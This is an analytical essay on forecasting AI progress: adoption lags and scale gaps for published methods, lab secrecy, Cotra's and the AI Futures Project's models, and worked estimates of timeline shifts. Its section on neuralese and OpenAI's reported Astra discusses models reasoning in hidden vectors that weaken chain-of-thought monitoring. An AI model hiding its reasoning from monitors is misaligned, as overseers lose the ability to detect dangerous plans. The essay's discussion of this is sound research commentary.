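Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while the compute behind the innovations in Barnett's catalogue grew 2.53-fold a year. If both trends hold, the scale gap roughly doubles every year and grows about thirtyfold in five years. Epoch AI's range for frontier compute growth is four- to sixfold a year. Even at the bottom of that range and the top of the range for Barnett's catalogue, the gap still widens by about 18 percent a year.

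The individual papers support this less clearly. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the median in the catalogue was about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 2022, 6 × 10^21 in 2023 and 1.2 × 10^23 in 2024. If frontier compute started at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew fivefold a year, it was about 450, 2,100 and 500 times the median in those years. With only four to eight papers a year, these medians are very noisy.

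The selection that affects the adoption lags also affects these medians. Researchers at DeepSeek or Meta wrote seven of the eight papers from 2024, because few methods from elsewhere could have reached a model by the end of that year. Those researchers had large clusters, so their experiments were unusually big. The scale gap for a typical university paper has probably widened faster than the medians suggest, but the catalogue can't show by how much.

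The gap also depends on whether "frontier" means the largest models or the most capable ones. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. IT之家 reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. If Barnett's trend holds, the median innovation of 2026 would use about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in its original experiments. The gap is then a factor of about 3,200 for Grok 4 and at most 640 for those Claude models. Forecasters interested in capabilities should normally use the smaller figure, because they need to know whether a method helps the most capable models.

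The choice of performance measure can also change whether a gap appears to close. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates. They prove that the difference between two of these developers eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100. The difference can last or keep growing if the measure has no limit.

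Suppose a paper's test model is trained with 10^21 FLOP and a frontier model with 10^24, and that the compute used for such models grows 2.53-fold and fivefold a year, respectively. Suppose also that loss above the irreducible floor falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. After ten years, the ratio of their compute has risen from 1,000 to about 900,000. The difference in loss is only about 7 percent larger than at the start, and later it shrinks. But the difference has almost doubled on a capability scale that rises with the logarithm of compute, as the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly does. The ratio of compute is the safest of these measures for judging whether a method will transfer, because the extrapolation from the test model to the frontier model is no shorter when the difference in loss is stable.

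### Capability gap

Most academic papers about language models test existing models on some task, such as diagnosing patients or answering legal questions, rather than propose new methods. They often conclude that "AI" can or cannot do the task, but better models are usually available by the time a reader sees the conclusion. In these cases deployed systems are ahead of the literature, which is the opposite of the gap that interests people who believe in an overhang of untested methods.

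The largest measurement so far is by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a database of scholarly works for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, which gave 112,303 candidates. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that evaluated named models on practical tasks. For each paper, the researchers calculated

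gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper,

where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six tested a model that was level with the frontier.

The measured gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, because the frontier had moved further ahead by the publication date. Assuming a delay of up to a year lowered it to 3.83 points.

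Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This is close to the result for a one-year delay, so a 180-day delay may be too short. But researchers who state their dates may also be more careful in other ways, including in their choice of model, and some fields are overrepresented, since 28 percent of medical papers gave a date compared with 5 percent of coding papers. It is therefore fairly certain that published tests tend to lag behind the frontier, but the typical gap could be anywhere from about 4 points to more than 10.

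Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", a name that has covered many models. Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead chose the likely model from the paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. The index also assigns a model the same score whether reasoning is on or off, which makes the measured gap too small when researchers left reasoning off. Only 21 percent of full texts on models that can reason at length disclosed this setting.

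### Why the capability gap grows

Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap grew by 4.07 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.75 to 4.45. The most obvious explanation is that academics have become slower to test new models, but faster progress at the frontier would have a similar effect. If the frontier advances g points a year and researchers test models that are τ years behind it, the gap is about

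g × τ.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A constant delay of nine months would put researchers 4.5 points behind at the slower rate and 10.5 at the faster one, so the capability gap could grow even if the delay stayed the same.

The gap also seems to have grown when measured in time, at least in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) measures the time between the release of the newest model family named in a study and the study's publication. Across 5,775 papers, the average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026.

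Some of that increase was bound to happen, because a model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter, and papers that keep naming it show a growing lag. If medical researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average lag would have reached about 33 months. They moved to newer models, but not fast enough to keep the lag constant.

Slow publication explains part of the lag. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, a small 2026 audit of 40 papers and reports, found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the work appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review. The 40 works were not a random sample, but a difference this large is probably real. To learn what current systems can do, forecasters should check recent preprints and tests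 by the laboratories and outside evaluators before relying on journals.

Scientists who use AI as a tool can be much further behind. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, reports that many scientists work with models three to six years old, most of them small. A small, old model may be adequate for sorting microscope images, so this lag is weak evidence that scientists would get better results from newer models. But because of the lag, a forecast of AI's effect on scientific output needs a separate estimate of how quickly scientists adopt new models.

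Forecasters should not count any of these figures as progress still to come. If a paper tests a model 10 points below the frontier, developers have already made those 10 points of progress, and the trend in finished models includes them. A forecaster who reads that AI fails at some task should check whether a current model still fails, since Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests.

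### What secrecy does to the measurements

Laboratories mostly don't disclose which methods they have tried. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added questions and companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models. Forecasters need the data and compute figures to estimate a compute-equivalent gain.

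The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are an exception. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Kaplan remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. The losses help outsiders estimate how fast G is growing, but they don't show which methods produced the growth, so they hardly help in determining which papers remain untested.

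Anthropic withheld that kind of information in its redactions to METR's report, described earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with internal data and found that the public report understated the acceleration. Estimates based on company documents may therefore be too low even when every statement in those documents is true.

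A slide attributed to Anthropic's presentation to investors shows how little a partial disclosure can reveal. It plots the company's "pretraining compute multiplier" for code from July 2024 to October 2026, on a logarithmic axis with no numbers. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, took the curve as evidence that efficiency gains were accelerating. A footnote describes the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought this made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic engineer called the footnote standard legal language. The slide's origin has not been independently confirmed. Even if it is genuine and accurate, it shows outsiders only the shape of the curve, not which methods contributed.

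Secrecy can make adoption lags look too long, because a closed model may have used a method long before an open one did. The true lag can be negative, with a method deployed before it is published. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe, and DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for such a model in January 2025. If the two recipes were similar, a frontier model used the method about four months before its first full description appeared. ChinaTalk mentions smuggled secrets, blog posts and conversations at San Francisco parties among the ways Chinese developers learn what has worked in America, so a paper from a lab that is behind may describe a method that a leading lab has used for months.

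A laboratory may already have tested a method at a larger scale than any published test. If the largest published test used 10^21 FLOP and the frontier is at 10^26, the scale gap for outsiders is a factor of 100,000. For a laboratory that has tried the method at 10^25, the gap is only a factor of 10. The public figure correctly describes how far outsiders have to extrapolate, but it greatly overstates how much the laboratory still has to find out.

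The capability gap is larger than the public record shows, because Gringras and Salahshoor could compare papers only with released models. The Indian Express reports that, besides the three recent unreleased Anthropic models mentioned earlier, METR identified one from as early as 2022. At 14 points a year, a public frontier four months behind the internal one trails it by almost 5 points.

Unreleased models can also change an estimate of how fast progress is accelerating. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 on the same kind of index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to its data on newer, unreleased models. The difference is fairly small, and the lower figure is within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Secrecy may therefore leave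 a forecaster with a roughly correct overall rate but almost no idea which methods produced it.

### Choosing a measure for a forecast

Suppose a university team publishes an optimizer that cuts the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model by 30 percent. To estimate when a frontier model might use it, a forecaster needs the adoption lag and q, the share of methods that developers ever adopt. To judge how uncertain the 30 percent is, the forecaster should use the scale gap, calculated from the largest single model the team trained. Measuring the gap in FLOP is appropriate for an optimizer, but the number of chips would be better for a faster way of running the same calculation.

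No public measure shows whether a laboratory already uses the optimizer. A forecaster can only assign a probability, which should rise with the method's age and with how easy it is to try. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories. An evaluator with inside access could find out whether one laboratory uses the optimizer, but might not be allowed to publish the answer.

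A forecast of what AI will be able to do in three years should start from the best current models and their rate of improvement. The adoption lag and the scale gap matter for that forecast only if they are changing in a way that would alter the rate. A widening scale gap could slow improvement, for example, if laboratories had to spend more of their compute checking outside ideas. But if these laboratories now develop most of the methods they use, as DeepSeek's and Meta's share of the 2024 papers weakly suggests, the difference in scale between university experiments and frontier training runs may matter less each year.

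## How forecasters have handled untested methods so far

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI used one number, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, to represent nearly everything researchers might later discover. The forecast didn't depend on any particular untested method. Cotra's number was much too low, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers this the main reason the forecast date was too late.

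### Cotra's single parameter

Cotra made five estimates of how much compute it might take to train an AI as capable as a person, each based on a comparison with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. The forecast date depended on how soon effective compute would reach a weighted average of the five.

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023. Epoch AI's later data showed 10.7-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the error came from methods, which improved about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold Cotra had assumed. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150. The rest of the error came from physical compute, which grew faster than expected partly because developers began to train each model for longer.

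The low figure came mainly from one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress toward human-level AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but nobody had yet trained a human-level system to improve on. Growth of 30 percent a year implies a halving time of about 32 months, twice what Hernandez and Brown had measured. Cotra also warned that this part of the model had received the least research.

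Davidson's version, which lets AI speed up its own development, had already moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the median became 2030. The correction would have had a smaller effect in Cotra's original model. If effective compute had to grow by a fixed total amount at a constant rate, growth of 10.7-fold instead of 3.6-fold would shorten 33 years to about 18, which gives 2038.

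A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other parameter if the one for algorithmic progress had been right. Alexander replied that only one study of algorithmic progress had existed. (Cotra also cited an earlier survey of six fields, but it mostly covered other kinds of software.) He added that the date would still have been far too late if Cotra had adjusted the study's figure in the other direction. The commenter pointed out that Cotra later shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. The model could therefore have produced other dates, but that doesn't show that anyone chose the date first.

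Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because he expected a paradigm shift that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander thinks that no such shift had happened by 2026. The nearest candidate is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and affected a measure that Cotra was not tracking. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research more usefully criticized Cotra for entering algorithmic progress as a fixed value instead of a range. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. A wide range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have helped more than any list of promising papers.

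### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Other forecasters have tried to predict when developers would adopt one particular method. Current reasoning models work through a hard problem by writing a *chain of thought*, a series of notes to themselves in ordinary language. To produce each token, the model passes a *hidden vector*, a list of thousands of numbers, through roughly 100 layers. It then chooses the token, adds it to the notes and starts again at the first layer. Later steps can use what each layer computed for earlier tokens, but results from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only through the chosen token.

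A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden vector of 8,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128,000 bits, though much of that may be useless for the next step. Researchers have therefore tried feeding the vector itself back into the model, a form of reasoning often called *neuralese*. If h_t is the final hidden vector at step t, and E converts a token into a vector, an ordinary model's next input is

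x_(t+1) = E(token chosen from h_t),

while a model that reasons in hidden vectors uses

x_(t+1) = h_t.

In late 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested a method called Coconut, in which a model reasons in hidden vectors instead of text. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on problems with written solutions. In stages, they replaced the first written step with hidden vectors, then the first two steps, and so on. On school mathematics problems, the model got 34.1 percent right, compared with 42.9 percent when it reasoned in text and 16.5 percent when it answered immediately. On a logic task that required searching among many possible paths, it got 97.0 percent right, compared with 77.5 percent in text, and needed fewer than a third as many steps.

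The method had one clear success and one clear failure, both in a model with about 1/5,000 as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, calls the benchmark results unimpressive and gives this as the reason nobody had scaled the method up.

### When forecasters expected adoption

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025, has a leading company adopt hidden-vector reasoning in March 2027, after a breakthrough made with the help of thousands of automated researchers. The scenario attributes the delay until then to the method making training inefficient. It expected better techniques to reduce this inefficiency, and post-training, where the inefficiency matters less, to become a larger share of training.

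The inefficiency comes from losing parallel computation. In pretraining, every token is already known, so a model can process a passage of 4,000 tokens in a single pass through its 100 layers. If each position needs the final hidden vector from the previous position, the same passage takes 4,000 passes in sequence, or 400,000 sequential layers of computation. In reinforcement learning, the model already has to generate its answers one token at a time, so it loses much less parallel computation.

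The Aether post gives six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against, and several concern this penalty. Until recently, companies had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, but xAI seemed to have used similar amounts for each with Grok 4. If that continued, the penalty would matter less. An argument against the transition is that a deeper computation takes longer for each batch of data. Training runs rarely last more than six months, so a slower model trains on fewer batches, and larger batches help only up to a point.

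Language also has an advantage for learning to reason, because the web contains an enormous amount of human reasoning in words and no comparable data exists in hidden vectors. A developer could convert a model after pretraining, as Meta did, but the retraining might cost more than the faster reasoning saves. Supporters reply that a model able to use both media can do everything a text-only model can, and can use hidden vectors wherever they are more efficient. That is true in principle, but it doesn't establish when developers would adopt the method.

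The post also cites past failure as evidence against neuralese, since researchers have known for 30 years that repeated loops make training unstable. This is reasonable evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that no laboratory had solved it, because laboratories disclose little. Readable reasoning is also valuable to customers who want to see why a model went wrong and to developers who monitor the reasoning for dangerous plans, but the post says companies would probably not give up much capability to keep it.

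In 2025, the post recorded forecasts from two prediction markets. Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* stood at 47 percent, and Leo Gao's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stood at 91 percent. The two forecasts are compatible, because Gao's question covered a much shorter period and a model can remain a Transformer while reasoning in hidden vectors.

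The answer to Roger's question is yes only if an AI uses at least a million serial operations to produce an answer, with no path of more than 100,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, that avoids text people can understand. The Aether post argues for a limit of 10,000 because current models are far below 100,000. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94 layers with about five such operations in each, so it performs about 470 between one token and the next.

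### What OpenAI adopted in Astra

In September 2026 a related method apparently reached the frontier. The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", in which data pass through some of the same layers several times before the model chooses a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki did not deny this. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra was a frontier model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics.

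Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the method with a four-layer model. If data pass through layers 2 and 3 three times, the path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which gives the model a depth of eight. The model then writes a token as usual, so the method only adds computation between one written token and the next. Unlike Coconut and the method in *AI 2027*, it does not replace the chain of thought with hidden vectors.

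By the Aether definition, Astra would still reason in text. Alexander supposes for illustration that GPT-4 had 120 layers. At five operations a layer, twice that depth is 1,200 operations, about an eighth of the stricter limit. A forecast of "neuralese by September 2026" would therefore be wrong by that definition, and a forecast that developers would keep the Transformer's single pass would apparently be wrong too. Neither market covered partial adoption, although developers often adopt methods in a limited form first.

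The history of recurrent depth also shows that a failed replication is weak evidence about later versions of a method. The 2018 Universal Transformer reused a layer in much the same way, and none of its 25 configurations in the Google replication described earlier matched an ordinary Transformer. In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and saved computation by basing its weight updates on only the last few loops. If OpenAI used something similar, the adoption lag was about 19 months from Geiping's paper or eight years from the Universal Transformer.

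No one outside OpenAI knows how much the method contributed to Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that it applies to only part of the model and can considerably reduce the compute needed for each prompt. But looping reuses the same parameters, so it gives a model no extra room to store knowledge. Alexander asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to compare the gains, and it estimated that doubling the depth with loops would be worth about 0.03 of a model generation, while doubling it with new layers would be worth 0.25. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but if this one is even roughly right, correctly predicting the month of adoption would have improved a capability forecast very little.

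Developers' decision to go further may depend as much on safety as on performance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text. Constantin adds that Pachocki and co-authors had asked developers in a 2025 paper to report such changes. Kahn reports that several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique. At the launch, however, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "withhold scaling" if monitoring degraded too far, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. Forecasts of adoption therefore have to include the chance that a company will choose not to use more of a method that works.

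Models may also get better at hidden reasoning without any new method. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that some architectural changes and a lower pretraining loss both improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Part of what forecasters expected from neuralese could therefore come from ordinary scaling, and existing trends already include those gains.

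### Modelling the research process

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published a model of the process that produces new methods. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's time horizon and estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to take over all of a project's coding. Effective compute grows with training compute and with the efficiency of the software, which in turn depends on research effort. In outline,

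research effort = number of experiments × average value of an experiment.

The number of experiments depends on both coding labour and compute, so automating the coding helps less and less once compute is the scarce input. The average value of an experiment depends on *research taste*, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Ideas also get harder to find, as in the model of a compute slowdown described earlier.

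The model's inputs don't include any named method. If a laboratory became better at picking good candidates from old papers, the model would represent this as better taste, and if the laboratory could run more large tests, as more compute for experiments. Forecasters can therefore use the model without knowing which paper will matter. However, it leaves out some possibilities, including a shift toward research that needs less compute. Lifland thinks such a shift could speed up progress after AI automates coding. Kokotajlo raises the idea of giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend, but this remains a suggestion.

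Both forecasters handled such omissions by adjusting the results by hand. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of data. Kokotajlo pushed the model's dates back by one year, and also considered whether AI lacked two abilities, learning continuously from experience and learning from fewer examples. Kokotajlo thought that both might be only a few years away, and that AI might not need either to speed up research dramatically.

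The new model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and human staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
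| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

None of these changes was made because a method failed or a paper looked less promising. Part of the change in the first row comes from accounting for diminishing returns. In the old model, an AI that permanently doubled the speed of research also doubled the growth rate of efficiency forever, which can't be right if ideas get harder to find. The rest comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate coding, and about half of that reduction corrects a programming error. The project says such corrections moved its dates more than new evidence about AI did.

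Research taste matters most after AI has automated research. If the first doubling of research speed takes a year and only improvements in taste contribute, five doublings would take 2.8 years in the old model, where each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. They would take 7.4 years in the median case of the new model, where each takes 1.2 times as long. But the new model leaves open whether doublings would speed up or slow down, because they still get faster in 38 percent of its simulations.

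Two months later, the AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The project considers that grade arguably too harsh. The scenario started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers, because METR had not yet published its study of the question. Progress in 2026 was faster. By October, events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

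### Why most recent forecasts were too low

Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

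Forecasters misjudged how much further reasoning models would improve, but not because they neglected an untested method. Reasoning models had been untested not long before, but OpenAI released its first ones in September 2024, before the researchers' survey and Todd's forecasts, so everyone could already see that the method worked at frontier scale.

Todd's own explanation is similar. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, those trends were about 6 and 14 points a year. A forecast that assumed 10 points a year would have been 6 points too low after 18 months, or about five months of progress at the faster rate. That error is far too small to explain a FrontierMath forecast that was wrong by more than three years.

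The rest came largely from misreading benchmark scores. Todd had not fully realized that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by equal numbers of percentage points will predict much too little progress once a benchmark leaves the low single digits. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that people could avoid this mistake with the same public information. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than that. The median forecast was also close on most other tests, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

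Some errors had little to do with research methods. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, even though capabilities had improved more slowly than in the scenario. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by then.

New methods that outsiders didn't know about may still have contributed to progress in 2026. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Company leaders have forecast relatively well, which is consistent with their having seen such results early. But they also have commercial reasons for optimism, and optimistic forecasts do well when progress is fast.

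The clearest case of forecasters missing an untested method predates anything Todd scored. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Outsiders forecast AI progress for more than a year without knowing this, and reading more papers would hardly have helped them, because the decisive evidence was in OpenAI's private experiments.

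## A worked estimate of what untested methods add to a forecast

A forecaster can estimate the combined effect of untested methods without seeing the laboratories' private experiments. Even with rough inputs, the forecaster can distinguish changes that would move a forecast by days from those that would move it by a year.

### The yearly contribution

Suppose a leading laboratory tests N published methods a year in models large enough to settle whether they work. A share p of these candidates succeed, and each success has a compute-equivalent gain of m. There is also a chance q each year that a rare, much larger advance becomes usable, with a gain of M. Gains multiply, so their logarithms add. In an average year the methods raise effective compute by a factor g, where

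ln g = N × p × ln m + q × ln M.

Let N = 20, p = 5 percent, m = 1.2, q = 5 percent and M = 50, all illustrative values. On average one candidate succeeds each year, so ordinary methods contribute a factor of 1.2. The large advance adds 0.05 × ln 50, or about 0.196, to the expected log growth, which is a factor of about 1.22. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.46× a year.

The large advance stands for something like the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a gain of about 77-fold over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and cites an earlier estimate of 60-fold.

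### The average year and the usual year

The two contributions are almost equal on average, but the one from large advances is much less steady. It is zero in 95 years out of 100. The chance of seeing no large advance is still 60 percent over ten years, and it stays above half for 13 years. Ordinary successes even out much sooner, since a laboratory would expect five from 100 candidates over five years and would almost never get none.

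For a single year, the median effect of the large advance is therefore a factor of 1, and its average on a logarithmic scale is 1.22. The ordinary average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.45. Multiplying a forecast by 3.45 each year would be badly misleading because dates depend on the logarithm of effective compute.

In the earlier example, training compute grows fourfold a year, G grows threefold, and the threshold is a thousand times today's effective compute. Steady twelvefold growth reaches it in 2.8 years. If the threefold figure already includes the average contribution of large advances, then without one, effective compute grows only 9.9-fold a year and reaches the threshold in 3.0 years. This happens in 86 percent of cases. In the other 14 percent, the date comes sooner and could be as early as 1.3 years from now. The average date is 2.84 years away and the median is 3.02, about two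 months later.

Many published forecasts are skewed the other way, because slow outcomes can stretch over decades. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland's adjusted forecast had a 10 percent chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. The mean of such a distribution is many years later than its median, so forecasters need to state which they are reporting.

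OpenAI's pretraining record shows uneven progress. After years of staying flat, the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and thezvi describes the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data. A forecast that extended the flat trend would have held for a while before becoming badly wrong.

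### What the trend already contains

The threefold yearly growth in G already includes the 1.46×, so adding it to a forecast would count it twice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, using a different method. It starts from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score, looks only at open models to remove the effect of competition, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. This measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so it supports the training figure only loosely.

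On a logarithmic scale, 1.46× is about a third of threefold growth. Better data, private methods and other factors account for the rest. Because past growth already includes this contribution, the right adjustment is zero if N, p, m, q and M are all the same as in the past. A forecaster who multiplied the trend by 1.46 anyway would predict that G grows 4.4-fold a year and would put the threshold more than four months too early.

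Forecasters should check which years their trend covers. A rate fitted to 2012–2023 already includes the effect of one large advance, the Transformer. If the trend covers only a few years without such an advance, the forecaster should add the 5 percent yearly chance of one as a separate scenario.

### When methods arrive sooner

Suppose laboratories have been adopting methods three years after publication and cut this lag to one year during 2027. In that year they adopt the methods published in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so ordinary methods contribute 1.2³, or 1.73×, instead of 1.2×. In 2028 they adopt only the methods published in 2027, and the contribution returns to 1.2×. The shorter lag brings two years of gains forward, a one-time increase of 1.2², or 1.44×.

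If G grows threefold a year, a 1.44× gain is worth four months of algorithmic progress. But it brings the forecast date forward by less than two months, because training compute is also growing, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If G grew tenfold a year, the same gain would be worth under two months of algorithmic progress. At the rate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it would be worth one month.

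The shorter lag would also bring forward any large advance in the papers from those two extra years. If q is 5 percent, there is about a 10 percent chance that those papers contain one.

A one-time jump and a faster trend can look the same at first. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations. Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or it might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. Either would be a jump that the company couldn't keep repeating. But if AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive, the faster pace should continue. Todd doubted that productivity had risen this much. Anthropic's later Claude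 Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the pre-Mythos trend by the company's own fit, which is consistent with a jump, though one model is weak evidence.

A large advance can also take years to deliver its full gain. OpenAI's reasoning models rose from about 137 points on Epoch AI's index in September 2024 to about 147 in April 2025, as developers extended the same approach. For a few years, a method like this affects a forecast as a higher growth rate would, and the forecaster has to guess when the gains will end.

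Growth returns to normal after a change in lag only if the methods don't speed up research itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to study a rule that laboratories must wait before using each new AI model in their own research. In the simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each day of waiting therefore delays superintelligence by more than two days, presumably because a laboratory working with a weaker research assistant takes longer to finish the next one. By the same logic, adopting methods that make AI better at research sooner could have an effect larger than 1.44×.

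### When laboratories test more or fewer methods

If the number of tests halves, ordinary methods contribute √1.2, or about 1.095×, a year instead of 1.2×. G's annual growth falls from threefold to about 2.74-fold and remains at that rate. If automation doubles the number of tests and the success rate holds, ordinary methods contribute 1.44× a year and G grows 3.6-fold a year.

Doubling the number of tests adds as much effective compute over the first two years as shortening the adoption lag does, and more after that. The table compares both changes with steady growth of twelvefold a year, which reaches a thousandfold threshold in 2.8 years and a millionfold threshold in 5.6. The chance of a large advance is the same throughout the table.

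| Change | Effect on effective compute | Shift in date, 1,000× threshold | Shift in date, 1,000,000× threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag falls from three years to one | 1.44× once | 1.8 months earlier | 1.8 months earlier |
| Tests halve | 9% less growth each year | 1.3 months later | 2.5 months later |
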